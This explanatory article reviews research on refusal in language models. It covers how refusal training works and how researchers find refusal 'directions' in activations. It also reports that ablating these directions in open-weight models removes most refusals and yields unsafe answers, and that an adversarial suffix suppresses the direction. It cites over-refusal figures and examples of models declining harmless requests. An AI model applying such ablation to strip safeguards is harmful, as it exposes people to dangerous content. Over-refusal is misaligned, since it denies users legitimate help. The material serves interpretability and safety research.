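# Suppressing the Internal Dimensions Behind Refusal in Language Models: Mechanism, Coherence and Robustness

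## What is refusal training, and where inside a model does it show?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers first fit it to a vast body of writing, in a stage called pretraining. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions, and further training on examples of dialogue turns it into a chat model. Refusal training is part of this later stage and makes the model decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. In this literature, "refusal" means declining to carry out a request, often with a stock apology. Researchers have reported that refusal depends heavily on a few signals among the thousands of numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and that suppressing these signals removes much of the refusal while the text stays fluent.

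### How developers teach refusal

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a target response, and adjust the model's parameters until those responses become more probable. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the recipe, the collection mixes ordinary instructions and their answers with harmful prompts and refusals, and training minimises the same quantity over both:

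loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the target response, and p is the probability that the model assigns to it. The formula has no term for harm, so the model learns to imitate refusals like any other text, and it learns which prompts to refuse only from the examples. According to the same paper's account of earlier work, when about 5% of the examples are refusals, models often respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), an early study of the method, found that too many safety examples made models overly cautious. This is usually called over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

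Besides imitation, developers can use preference optimisation or reasoning-augmented fine-tuning. In preference optimisation, they supply two responses to each prompt and train the model to favour the better one. In reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, they train the model on text that works through why a request is safe or harmful before answering or refusing. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied all three methods to the pretrained versions of three models with eight or nine billion parameters. They gave each model 420 harmful requests, some plain and some disguised, and used a second language model as a judge to label the responses. They then computed the attack success rate, which is the share of requests where the judge decided that the model had complied. They also tested 250 harmless requests that look dangerous.

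| Model | Training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | pretraining only | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | imitation | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | imitation with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | preference | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | pretraining only | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | imitation | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | imitation with reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | preference | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | pretraining only | 33.3% | 17.2% |
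| | imitation | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | imitation with reasoning | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | preference | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Plain imitation performed worst of the three methods on both measures, in every model. It also generalized poorly to a separate set of 2,000 adversarial requests, where it reduced Llama's attack success rate only from 55.5% to 47.8%. The comparison between methods is imperfect because the preference runs used a different set of prompts from the other two, and the over-refusal figures come from a search for stock phrases. Still, the table shows that "refusal-trained" models can behave very differently from one another.

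Safety training no longer aims only at refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes refusal as the most common approach, but notes a growing body of work on responses that give an explanation or offer a safe alternative. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and credits any help the model can still safely give, rather than training it to either answer or refuse. It compares GPT-5, which was trained this way, with the older o3, and finds that the new approach improved both safety on dual-use prompts and helpfulness. Counting refusals captures less of what safety training does in a model trained this way.

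### From tokens to a response

The questions "Which bath bomb suits dry skin?" and "How do I make a bomb?" share a word. Software first cuts each request into tokens and wraps it in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's text ends and where the response begins. The model then replaces each token with its input embedding, a list of numbers from a table with one row per token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a typical model, which has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers.

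If "bomb" is a single token, the table gives it the same list of numbers in the question about the bath and the question about the weapon, because the lookup doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. Some models also add a code for the token's position, but that code contains no information about the neighbouring tokens. The model therefore has to distinguish the two requests in a later step.

It comes from the layers. Chat models of the present kind are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position by itself. Both add their output to the running list of numbers, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*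 (2026) both write it out:

new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

An activation is this list of numbers at a later layer, when it includes information from the context. After the last layer has added to the activation, a final matrix converts it into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

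Attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the last position before the response can draw on the entire request, while earlier positions within the request cannot. In a chat model, that last position holds one of the template's markers. A refusal usually shows in the first few words of the response, so the activations at this position are an obvious place to look for its cause.

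A word's activations become more specific to its context in deeper layers. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared the same word's activations across different sentences using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Similarity fell with depth in all three models. In the last layer of GPT-2, the only one of the three with the backward-looking attention of today's chat models, activations of the same word were almost as context-specific as the measure allows. On average, one fixed list of numbers per word could explain less than 5% of the variation in its activations. GPT-2 is small by present standards, but today's models share its additive design.

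### Concepts as directions

Models seem to represent more concepts than they have units, so most units take part in representing several. This makes it hard to find a concept by examining an activation's 4,096 numbers one at a time. Researchers instead look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of those numbers.

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, and that two harmless requests produce (5, −1) and (−3, 5) while two harmful ones produce (4, 6) and (8, 3). Neither coordinate alone separates the two groups, because on each one a harmless request has a higher value than a harmful request (5 against 4 on the first, 5 against 3 on the second). But multiplying the first coordinate by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adding the results, gives 2.2 for both harmless requests and 7.2 for both harmful ones. The weights (0.6, 0.8) define a direction in the plane, and the sum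 measures how far along that direction an activation lies, which is called its component. The "dimensions" in studies of refusal are usually directions in this sense. Other concepts can be represented the same way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a direction for furriness, along which inputs about cats have a large component.

There are reasons to expect concepts to take this form. Layers communicate by adding lists of numbers to one another, and reading something back out of the total takes the least computation when done with a weighted sum. The final step from activation to scores is also a set of weighted sums. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to word embeddings of 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". It also reviews mathematical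 work showing that the usual training objective favours linear structure. That work covers only the last layer, but experiments find the clearest directions in earlier layers, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch.

The survey lists some concepts that models don't encode as directions, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. It is therefore false that all concepts are directions, and the weaker claim that some are is too loose to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that one can test the idea only for a stated model, place in the model, concept and dataset. The choice of concept can decide the result. In a model trained on records of Othello games, researchers reached 62 to 75% accuracy when they looked for a direction that separates black pieces from white ones, and 99% when they looked for one that separates "mine" from "yours".

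Lee and colleagues also stress, in a point important for refusal, that an observer may be able to read a concept from a direction in the activations even if later layers don't use that direction. Showing that the model uses it requires changing the component along that direction and checking whether the output changes as expected.

### Where harm and refusal appear

The most detailed trace of a single refusal is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researchers built an approximate copy of parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 30 million "features", units that often match a concept a person can name, and traced how these features influenced one another. When a user asks how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with "make", these activate features for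 making a bomb, and then features for requests about dangerous weapons. These, combined with features for user-assistant dialogue, activate a cluster of features for harmful requests and refusals. That cluster makes the model more likely to begin its reply with "I", as Claude's refusals very often do.

So the word is only the first step toward refusal. In a second example, which contains no dangerous word, the model will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia but refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas.

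Lindsey and colleagues also offer a hypothesis about where these links come from. Features for particular dangers were active mostly in text like that used in pretraining, while the general "harmful request" features were active mostly in dialogue, and feature sets built from pretraining text alone contained very few refusal features. This suggests that pretraining supplies the concepts of harm and fine-tuning connects them to refusal. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, reports a compatible finding, that concepts related to trustworthiness become separable along directions early in pretraining. If the hypothesis is right, refusal training adds a connection to a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects without changing that knowledge, so cutting the connection might leave the knowledge intact. The evidence is limited, because the method gave Lindsey and colleagues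 satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes.

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) studied how single words affect refusal. They appended a harmful word such as "bomb", or a paired neutral word such as "garden", to otherwise identical prompts and compared the activations just before the response. Different harmful words shifted these activations in much the same direction. On 130 prompts that all eight models in the study had answered, adding one word raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

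For one of the models, the team measured the shift that each of 71,583 words causes. A regression on a word's input embedding predicted the shift well, with a correlation of 0.78. The embedding identifies the word, and later layers add the push towards refusal. The team checked whether the embedding already contained this push and found that a word's own context-free component along the direction had almost no positive relation to its effect (correlations between −0.35 and 0.04). A word's effect also depends on its context. "Bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile of all words when it followed harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse, and at the 70th when it followed harmless prompts that the model almost always answers.

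### Typing prompts and changing the internals

Someone who uses a chat model through a website controls only the input tokens. Clever wording may lead to activations that produce no refusal, but the user has to find that wording by trial and error, and the company that runs the model can watch the attempts. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, list input filters, rate limits, monitoring and revocable access as measures the company can add around the model.

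Someone with internal access to a model can read its activations during a response, change them before the next layer receives them, or rewrite the parameters to make the change permanent. Developers have this access to their own models, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. They face no filter or monitor and no limit on the number of attempts. Arditi and colleagues used this kind of access to study 13 open-weight chat models and reported that each has a refusal direction, which reduces refusal when removed and induces it when added.

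How to interpret that result depends on four questions. How do researchers find the signals and distinguish a cause of refusal from something that merely accompanies it? How does suppressing the signals change a model's responses? How much of the model's ability remains afterwards, beyond writing fluent sentences? And what do the answers imply about the safety training that produced the refusals?

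## How do researchers find the dimensions linked to refusal?

Researchers usually compare a model's activations on harmful requests, which it mostly refuses, with its activations on harmless ones, which it mostly answers. They record the activations at the same point in every prompt and look for a direction along which the two groups differ. Computing this direction is simple, but interpreting it is harder because harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways besides whether the model refuses them.

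### Subtracting averages

The simplest version, called difference of means, averages the activations in each group and subtracts:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Each average has as many numbers as a single activation, and so does r. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the harmful requests average (4, 3) and the harmless ones average (1, −1). Then r = (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and a length of 1. As in the earlier example, the direction mixes both coordinates. Along this direction, the harmful average has a component of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 and the harmless average has one of −0.2, so the two averages are 5 apart.

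Averaging keeps what the requests in a group have in common, while details that vary from request to request tend to cancel out. Subtracting one group's average from the other's then removes what both groups share, such as the chat template.

Arditi and colleagues estimated their refusal directions from 128 harmful requests and 128 everyday instructions. They calculated the difference between the average activations for the two sets at several places in each model. They then tested these differences by removing or adding them, and kept the one that changed refusals most with little effect on other behaviour.

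### Training a classifier instead

Researchers can also train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. When such a classifier reads activations, they call it a linear probe. The commonest kind, logistic regression, turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and w then serves as the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while the classifier takes every training activation into account.

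The two methods can disagree even on simple data. The previous section used four requests, with harmless activations at (5, −1) and (−3, 5) and harmful ones at (4, 6) and (8, 3). The averages are (1, 2) and (6, 4.5), so the difference of means is (5, 2.5), or about (0.89, 0.45) at unit length. Logistic regression converges on the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups when they are perfectly separable, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) note in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how models represent true and false statements. In this example that direction is (0.6, 0.8), which leaves a gap of 5, compared with 2.2 for the difference of means.

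The classifier and the difference of means give different directions because requests within each group vary a lot along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8). The classifier gives that variation no weight. The difference of means includes some of it, because the harmful pair happens to lie further along that direction on average (2.1 against −0.4). Ignoring the direction is right if it represents topic, but discards relevant information if it is part of how the model represents harm.

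Marks and Tegmark argue for averages with a hypothetical model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another, not at right angles to the first. Training a classifier tilts its weights to cancel interference from the unrelated property. This makes the classifier more accurate, but its direction no longer matches the model's truth direction. Averaging avoids the problem as long as the property is equally common among true and false statements. In their experiments on Llama-2 models, differences of means classified statements about as well as the alternatives and had more influence on the models' output.

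EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, gives a mathematical reason for this influence. Roughly, if a linear classifier has learned anything about a two-way distinction, a step along the difference of means raises its score. So if a model detects a concept linearly, researchers can expect such a step to push in the right direction, even if they don't know exactly how the model detects it.

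The advantage doesn't hold for every behaviour, though. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared logistic regression with difference of means on one eight-billion-parameter Llama model, though they did not test refusal. They scaled every direction so that one unit would move the average activation from one group to the other. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detecting the behaviour and difference of means was better at producing it. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), the result was reversed, and they attribute part of the reversal to the data.

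Their result also shows why accurate prediction is poor evidence of a cause. If the harmful requests in a dataset are longer than the harmless ones, a direction that correlates with length will predict refusals, but lengthening a question about gardening won't make a model refuse it. The causal test from the previous section is therefore still needed.

### What else differs between the groups

Harmful requests in research datasets tend to be short demands for dangerous instructions, while harmless ones are often everyday questions about cooking or health. The two groups may therefore differ in topic, tone, length and phrasing, and both methods pick up any consistent difference. Researchers call these unwanted differences confounds.

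In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for confounds in classifiers that several earlier studies had proposed for detecting harmful requests. They trained linear classifiers on activations from seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. These classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections as the training data, but a much simpler program that only counted words and short phrases in the requests usually exceeded 95%. High accuracy on these collections is therefore no evidence that a classifier has found a representation of harm.

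The team then tried requests that separate harm from its usual wording. In one test, they had a language model replace the dangerous content of harmful requests with something innocent but keep the grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In another, they also reworded these innocent versions. Some tests used only three of the seven models.

| Requests tested | Share that the classifiers labelled harmful |
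|---|---|
| Harmful, from collections not used in training | 0–43% |
| Harmless, from a collection not used in training | 5–21% |
| Innocent versions of harmful requests, same phrasing | 63–92% |
| Innocent versions of harmful requests, reworded | 0–17% |
| Harmless requests with alarming words | 40–80% |

The classifiers missed most harmful requests from unfamiliar collections and wrongly flagged requests about bread as harmful when the phrasing was familiar. The requests with alarming words came from XSTest, a collection designed to expose over-refusal. One of them asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

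Requests of this kind help distinguish between competing explanations of a direction. The Python question should have a large component along a direction that tracks vocabulary and a small one along a direction that tracks harm. If the direction tracks refusal, the component should be large when the model refuses the question and small when it answers. The results of Wang and colleagues fit the vocabulary explanation best, but most of the classifiers read the last layer, where activations are close to becoming scores for the next token, and the researchers did not test whether any direction affects the models' behaviour. Models can also recognise a danger that no single word reveals, as when Claude refused to advertise a mixture of bleach and ammonia, so the problem may lie more in the training collections than in the models.

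Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones also mixes the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Better wording can't fix this confound. To separate recognition from refusal, researchers need cases where the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model had refused them. In a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, they calculated the standard difference by subtracting the average for harmless requests that the model answered from the average for harmful requests that it refused. They compared this with the difference between refused and answered requests of the same kind. The cosine similarity was about 0.47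 when both groups were harmful and about 0.10, close to a right angle, when both were harmless. The second figure is low even for unrelated averages, because both differences subtract the average for harmless requests that the model answered, and their similarity would be 0.5 if the three averages were equally far apart.

In this model, then, the standard direction mostly reflects the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, and captures little of what happens when the model refuses a harmless request by mistake. The similarity of 0.10 between the standard direction and the one for mistaken refusals is too low to be explained by instability in the estimates. Mistaken refusals are rare in the data, and their direction was less stable from sample to sample (0.77 similarity between repeated estimates, against 0.92 for the standard direction). The standard direction may still cause refusal,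 since the model may usually refuse because it recognises harm.

### Matching the groups and changing the requests

Matching the groups can control for differences in topic and phrasing. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 matched sets of requests in which a small edit changes whether the model should refuse. For example, one version of a request for a phone number might name a private person, and another an organisation with a public number. The researchers kept only the sets on which all six models in the study refused and answered as intended, which excluded borderline cases.

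Classifiers trained on these requests separated safety refusals from their harmless counterparts with 82 to 86% accuracy. Wang and colleagues had reported over 98% with unmatched groups, but the two studies used different models and classifiers, so matching may explain only part of the drop. Adding the matched differences to the activations still generally made models refuse harmless requests more often, strongly in one Llama model and only slightly in a Gemma model.

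Matching can also remove too much, so a cleaner comparison does not always give a direction with more influence on the model. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) reports that differences between topic-matched groups had almost no effect on refusal in a two-billion-parameter model, but the test used only ten harmful requests. Son and colleagues' results suggest that this is not a general rule.

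Joad and colleagues also measured how much the estimate depends on which requests are used. They drew 100 random samples of 64 requests from a pool of about 20,000 and compared the direction from each sample with the direction from the whole pool. The average similarity was 0.96 and the lowest was 0.90, so the choice of sample made little difference. When they compared directions from that pool with one from XSTest, where harmless requests resemble harmful ones, the similarity fell to 0.70. Directions for different types of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime or because the request is incomplete, typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

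These figures are still far above chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of coordinates almost always have a similarity close to zero. But they show that an estimate can be stable for the wrong reason. If all the harmful requests in a pool share a style, every sample from the pool will contain that style, and the resulting directions will agree with one another even if much of the difference comes from style.

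### Erasing an attribute from word vectors

Researchers used the same linear algebra on word embeddings years before anyone applied it to refusal. In *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues derived a gender direction from differences between paired words such as "she" and "he". They then removed the component along that direction from the embeddings of words that should be gender-neutral, such as occupations.

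With u as the unit vector and x·u as the component, the removal is:

new x = x − (x·u) u

In the toy case at the start of this section, the harmful average (4, 3) has a component of 4.8 along (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84) leaves (1.12, −0.84). The harmless average (1, −1) has a component of −0.2, and removing it also leaves (1.12, −0.84), so the two averages are now the same.

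Some of the information can remain after this treatment. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that words with similar gender stereotypes still clustered together in the treated embeddings, and that a classifier could still recover much of the bias the treatment was supposed to remove. A direction taken from a few word pairs captures only part of what distinguishes stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones, so the rest stays in the embeddings.

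Later methods are meant to be more thorough. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), as Brugere and colleagues describe it, trains a linear classifier for the attribute, removes the classifier's direction, and repeats. The four-request example shows why one round may not be enough. Removing the classifier's direction, (0.6, 0.8), leaves the harmless requests with components of 4.6 and −5.4 along the remaining direction, and the harmful ones with −0.4 and 4.6. A new classifier that labels everything above −1 as harmful still gets three of the four right. Each further round removes more of the attribute, but also any other information that lies along the same direction.

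LEACE, a method from 2023, calculates the removal in a single step. It provably stops every linear classifier from detecting the attribute, and it changes the activations as little as possible. EleutherAI reports that, for a distinction between two groups, removing the difference of means is both necessary and sufficient to erase all the information a linear classifier could use. Subtracting the component along r also achieves this, but changes the activations more than LEACE does. This result gives a firmer basis to the simple method of comparing averages.

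However, the guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If we remove the difference-of-means direction, (5, 2.5), from the four requests, they differ only in their position along a line perpendicular to it. Both groups have the same average position on that line, so comparing averages can't separate them. But both harmless requests lie 4.5 from that average, one on each side, and both harmful requests lie 2.2 from it, so a classifier that measures distance from the average can still separate the groups perfectly. A model's feed-forward blocks can compute nonlinear functions, so its later layers could in principle use this difference in distance.

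The guarantee also applies only to requests like those used to compute the averages. Joad and colleagues found a similarity of 0.70 between directions from two collections, so removing one direction would leave about 71% of the other's length (√(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71). An attribute that is linearly undetectable in one collection may therefore remain easy to detect in another.

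## What happens to refusals when those dimensions are removed or weakened?

Researchers can test whether a direction causes refusal by zeroing, shrinking, or adding to an activation's component along that direction while the model runs.

### Changing one component

Ablation sets the component to zero, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for gender in word embeddings:

x′ = x − (u·x) u

Here u is the refusal direction and u·x the component. Attenuation subtracts only a fraction a of the component, where a lies between 0 and 1:

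x′ = x − a (u·x) u

With a = 0 nothing changes, and with a = 1 the result is ablation. In the toy case, the harmful average (4, 3) has a component of 4.8 along u, and ablation turned it into (1.12, −0.84). Half attenuation subtracts 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, 1.92), which gives (2.56, 1.08) and leaves a component of 2.4. Both operations leave the rest of the activation unchanged, so the component along (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to u, is −1.4 before and after. The same holds with 4,096 coordinates, at least until the next layer computes its output from the altered activation.

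A later layer could reverse attenuation by doubling the halved component, which would restore (4, 3) exactly. Ablation is irreversible because it sets that component to zero in every activation, so a later layer could only estimate the old value from the other coordinates.

Addition shifts the activation by the whole difference of means, r = (3, 4):

x′ = x + r

This moves the average harmless activation from (1, −1) to (4, 3), which is the harmful average.

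Ablation isn't quite the reverse of this, because the harmless average has a component of −0.2, not 0. To make a harmful request look harmless along u, a researcher would have to set its component to the harmless average's value. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, propose doing so by adding a correction, where m is the harmless average:

x′ = x − (u·x) u + (u·m) u

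In the toy case, the correction is −0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.12, −0.16), which turns (1.12, −0.84) into the harmless average, (1, −1). The harmless average is only 0.2 from zero along u, so the correction hardly matters here, but the gap could be larger. If both averages lay 10 units further along u, at 14.8 and 9.8, their difference r would be the same, but ablation would still set the component along u to zero for both harmful and harmless requests, far below any value the model normally computes.

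Marshall and colleagues argue that activations often do lie far from zero, and that a value of zero need not mean a behaviour is absent. They ran into the problem with a recurrent model, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back with attention. Ablation made the model produce strings of digits and word fragments, but with the corrected version of ablation it wrote normal sentences. Ablation seems to disrupt transformers less. When Arditi and colleagues plotted activations from a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model, ablation moved those for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones, without moving the harmless ones far.

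### The experiment on thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues ran the founding experiment on refusal, using 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They tested removal on 100 harmful instructions that they had not used to calculate the directions, in ten categories ranging from harassment to malware. They ablated the refusal direction throughout each model because a later layer could otherwise restore it. Each model always generated the most probable next token, so its word choice was not random.

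The models refused nearly all the instructions before ablation. Ablation sharply reduced refusals, and unsafe answers replaced them. In Llama-3 8B, the share of responses containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a classifier labelled safe fell from 97% to 15%. With 100 instructions, the standard error of each share is at most 5 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain these drops. More responses were safe than contained a refusal phrase after ablation because a response can be safe without refusing. For example, when asked to prove that the Earth is flat, one ablated model explained that it is round.

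For the addition test, the team took 100 harmless instructions that the models normally answered and added r to the activations. The models then refused. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that the poses can strain the body, and declined to list some English verbs, saying that this would be illegal and unethical. Such explanations for refusing harmless requests suggest that the stated reason for a refusal can be a poor guide to its cause.

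Arditi and colleagues asked the ablated Llama-3 8B to repeat the sentence with which it had earlier refused a request, and it did so without trouble. This suggests that ablation does more than stop a model from producing certain words. They also showed it a list of requests and asked which ones it would reject. It still picked out the harmful ones, even though it no longer refused such requests, but its explanations made little sense.

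### Why removal and addition belong together

Removing a direction may reduce refusals only because it damages the model, since a model that produces only gibberish refuses nothing. Adding a direction can show that it triggers an apology, but not that the model relies on that direction when it normally refuses a harmful request.

The two tests also rule out different arrangements inside the model. If a model refuses when either of two signals is strong, adding one signal induces refusal, but removing it changes nothing because the other still triggers refusal. If the model refuses only when both signals are strong, removing either one stops the refusal, but adding one alone doesn't produce it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap activations between runs, describes a circuit of the second kind. Disrupting any of its three components destroys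 the behaviour, but only one of them, a single neuron, can restore it by itself.

The refusal directions passed both tests. A direction that matched only one of the two signals would have failed at least one test. Each direction might match more than one signal, since a difference of means picks up whatever separates the groups. Later work has also challenged the idea that refusal depends on a single signal.

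Neuroscientists used to reason about brain regions in the same way. They used damage to test which regions were necessary for a task, and measured activity as a guide to which were sufficient. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, they hoped that combining the two would identify the necessary and sufficient regions for each task. They gave up that hope when they found that different brain systems can produce the same behaviour. Language model researchers have an easier time because they can run the same prompt twice and change only one component, but redundancy is still a problem for them.

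A third check compares the refusal direction with random ones, to test whether any change of the same size would reduce refusals. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in eight recent models, using the direction along which harmful words shift the activations. Random directions of equal length changed the refusal rate by at most 2 percentage points. The team then enlarged the random changes to between 1.7 and 4.7 times their original size, so that they altered the models' predictions on harmless prompts as much as the refusal direction did. The random directions still had less effect on refusal in every model.

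*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports a starker contrast in a model that accepts spoken requests. The paper divides the probability that a response opens with a typical refusal word by the probability that it opens with a typical compliance word, then takes the logarithm of that ratio. In one test, ablating the refusal direction lowered the logarithm by 7.10, dividing the ratio by about 1,200. Ablating random directions changed the logarithm by no more than 0.02, or the ratio by about 2%.

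All of these tests intervene on the model's internals, but Arditi and colleagues also examined a case where a prompt alone defeats refusal. Appending a certain nonsensical string to harmful requests made a small Qwen model answer them. On 128 requests, the string also weakened the refusal direction in the activations until they resembled those for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it strong. This links the direction to a failure of refusal that occurs without editing activations, but the analysis covers only one string in one model.

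### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction in each model as both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but they showed something narrower than those words can easily suggest. In their experiment, the models seldom refused the test instructions once the component along that direction was set to zero, which is the sense in which it was necessary. It was sufficient in that raising the component made the models refuse harmless instructions while the rest of the model worked as before.

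Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to illustrate the danger of concluding too much from an intervention. They argue that an intervention supports the claim that changing these activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but doesn't establish that the direction is the only mechanism of refusal or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. They call such a direction a control handle, which may mix several concepts and may be one of many that work. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, they judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

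The founding study includes a clear exception to the claim that these dimensions are necessary for refusal. In a separate test with 159 harmful requests, Arditi and colleagues compared ablated models with and without a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the user's message. The unmodified models in the comparison had their usual system prompts.

| Model | Attack success rate, unmodified | After ablation, with system prompt | After ablation, without system prompt |
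|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With its system prompt in place, the largest Llama-2 model complied with fewer than one in twenty requests even after ablation. Ablated Qwen models complied far more often, and the difference seems to lie in how strongly each family responds to system prompts rather than in the prompts' wording. Llama-2's prompt tells the model at length to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's merely describes it as a helpful assistant. Yet two ablated Qwen models given Llama-2's prompt still had attack success rates of 75.5% and 78.0%. Across twelve system prompts, ablated Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and ablated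 Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9.

The system prompt gives the developer of an open-weight model little protection, since anyone who can ablate a direction can also leave out the prompt. But its effect does qualify the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. Llama-2 evidently has some way of declining harmful requests that ablation leaves intact, and a written instruction can trigger it. The direction was necessary for most refusals when the model had no such instruction.

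Whether a refusal direction is enough to cause refusal also depends on the rest of the model. Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal directions of four chat models in the pretrained versions of the same models. Activations there already lined up with the direction on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Yet pretrained models don't refuse as chat models do, so a strong component along the direction can't be enough by itself. Later training has to connect it to refusal, as Lindsey and colleagues' hypothesis would predict.

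Not all refusals depend on this direction. Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from safety refusals and found that models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or asked for something beyond a language model's abilities.

The 13 chat models date from 2024 or earlier, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to larger or later ones. Results from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, give some grounds for that caution. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that ablation increased harmful compliance in all four models studied, but that refusal was harder to separate from general ability than in ordinary chat models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a more negative result for one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B. Ablating a direction taken from the end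 of the prompt overturned only 4% of refusals on new requests while keeping the output coherent. Ablating another direction, averaged over the model's written reasoning, removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent.

These two papers need not contradict each other. The first reports the distribution of harmfulness scores for the responses, which can rise even if most refusals remain. The second counts overturned refusals and excludes incoherent text. Still, we can't use the near-complete loss of refusal in Llama-3 8B to predict what the same operation would do to a current reasoning model.

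### Weakening instead of removing

Most of this evidence concerns complete removal rather than attenuation. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) uses the attenuation formula with an adjustable strength *a*, but tests only values greater than 1, which reverse the component's sign. With *a* = 2, 4.8 becomes −4.8. This is a stronger intervention than ablation, so the results don't show what a partial reduction would do.

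Zhang and colleagues come closer by adding or subtracting fixed amounts of each model's direction. Adding the full amount to prompts raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. Subtracting it from prompts with a harmful word appended lowered the rate by 9 to 28 points. Smaller amounts always had smaller effects in the same direction. This is consistent with the component having a graded influence on refusal and hard to reconcile with a simple on-off switch.

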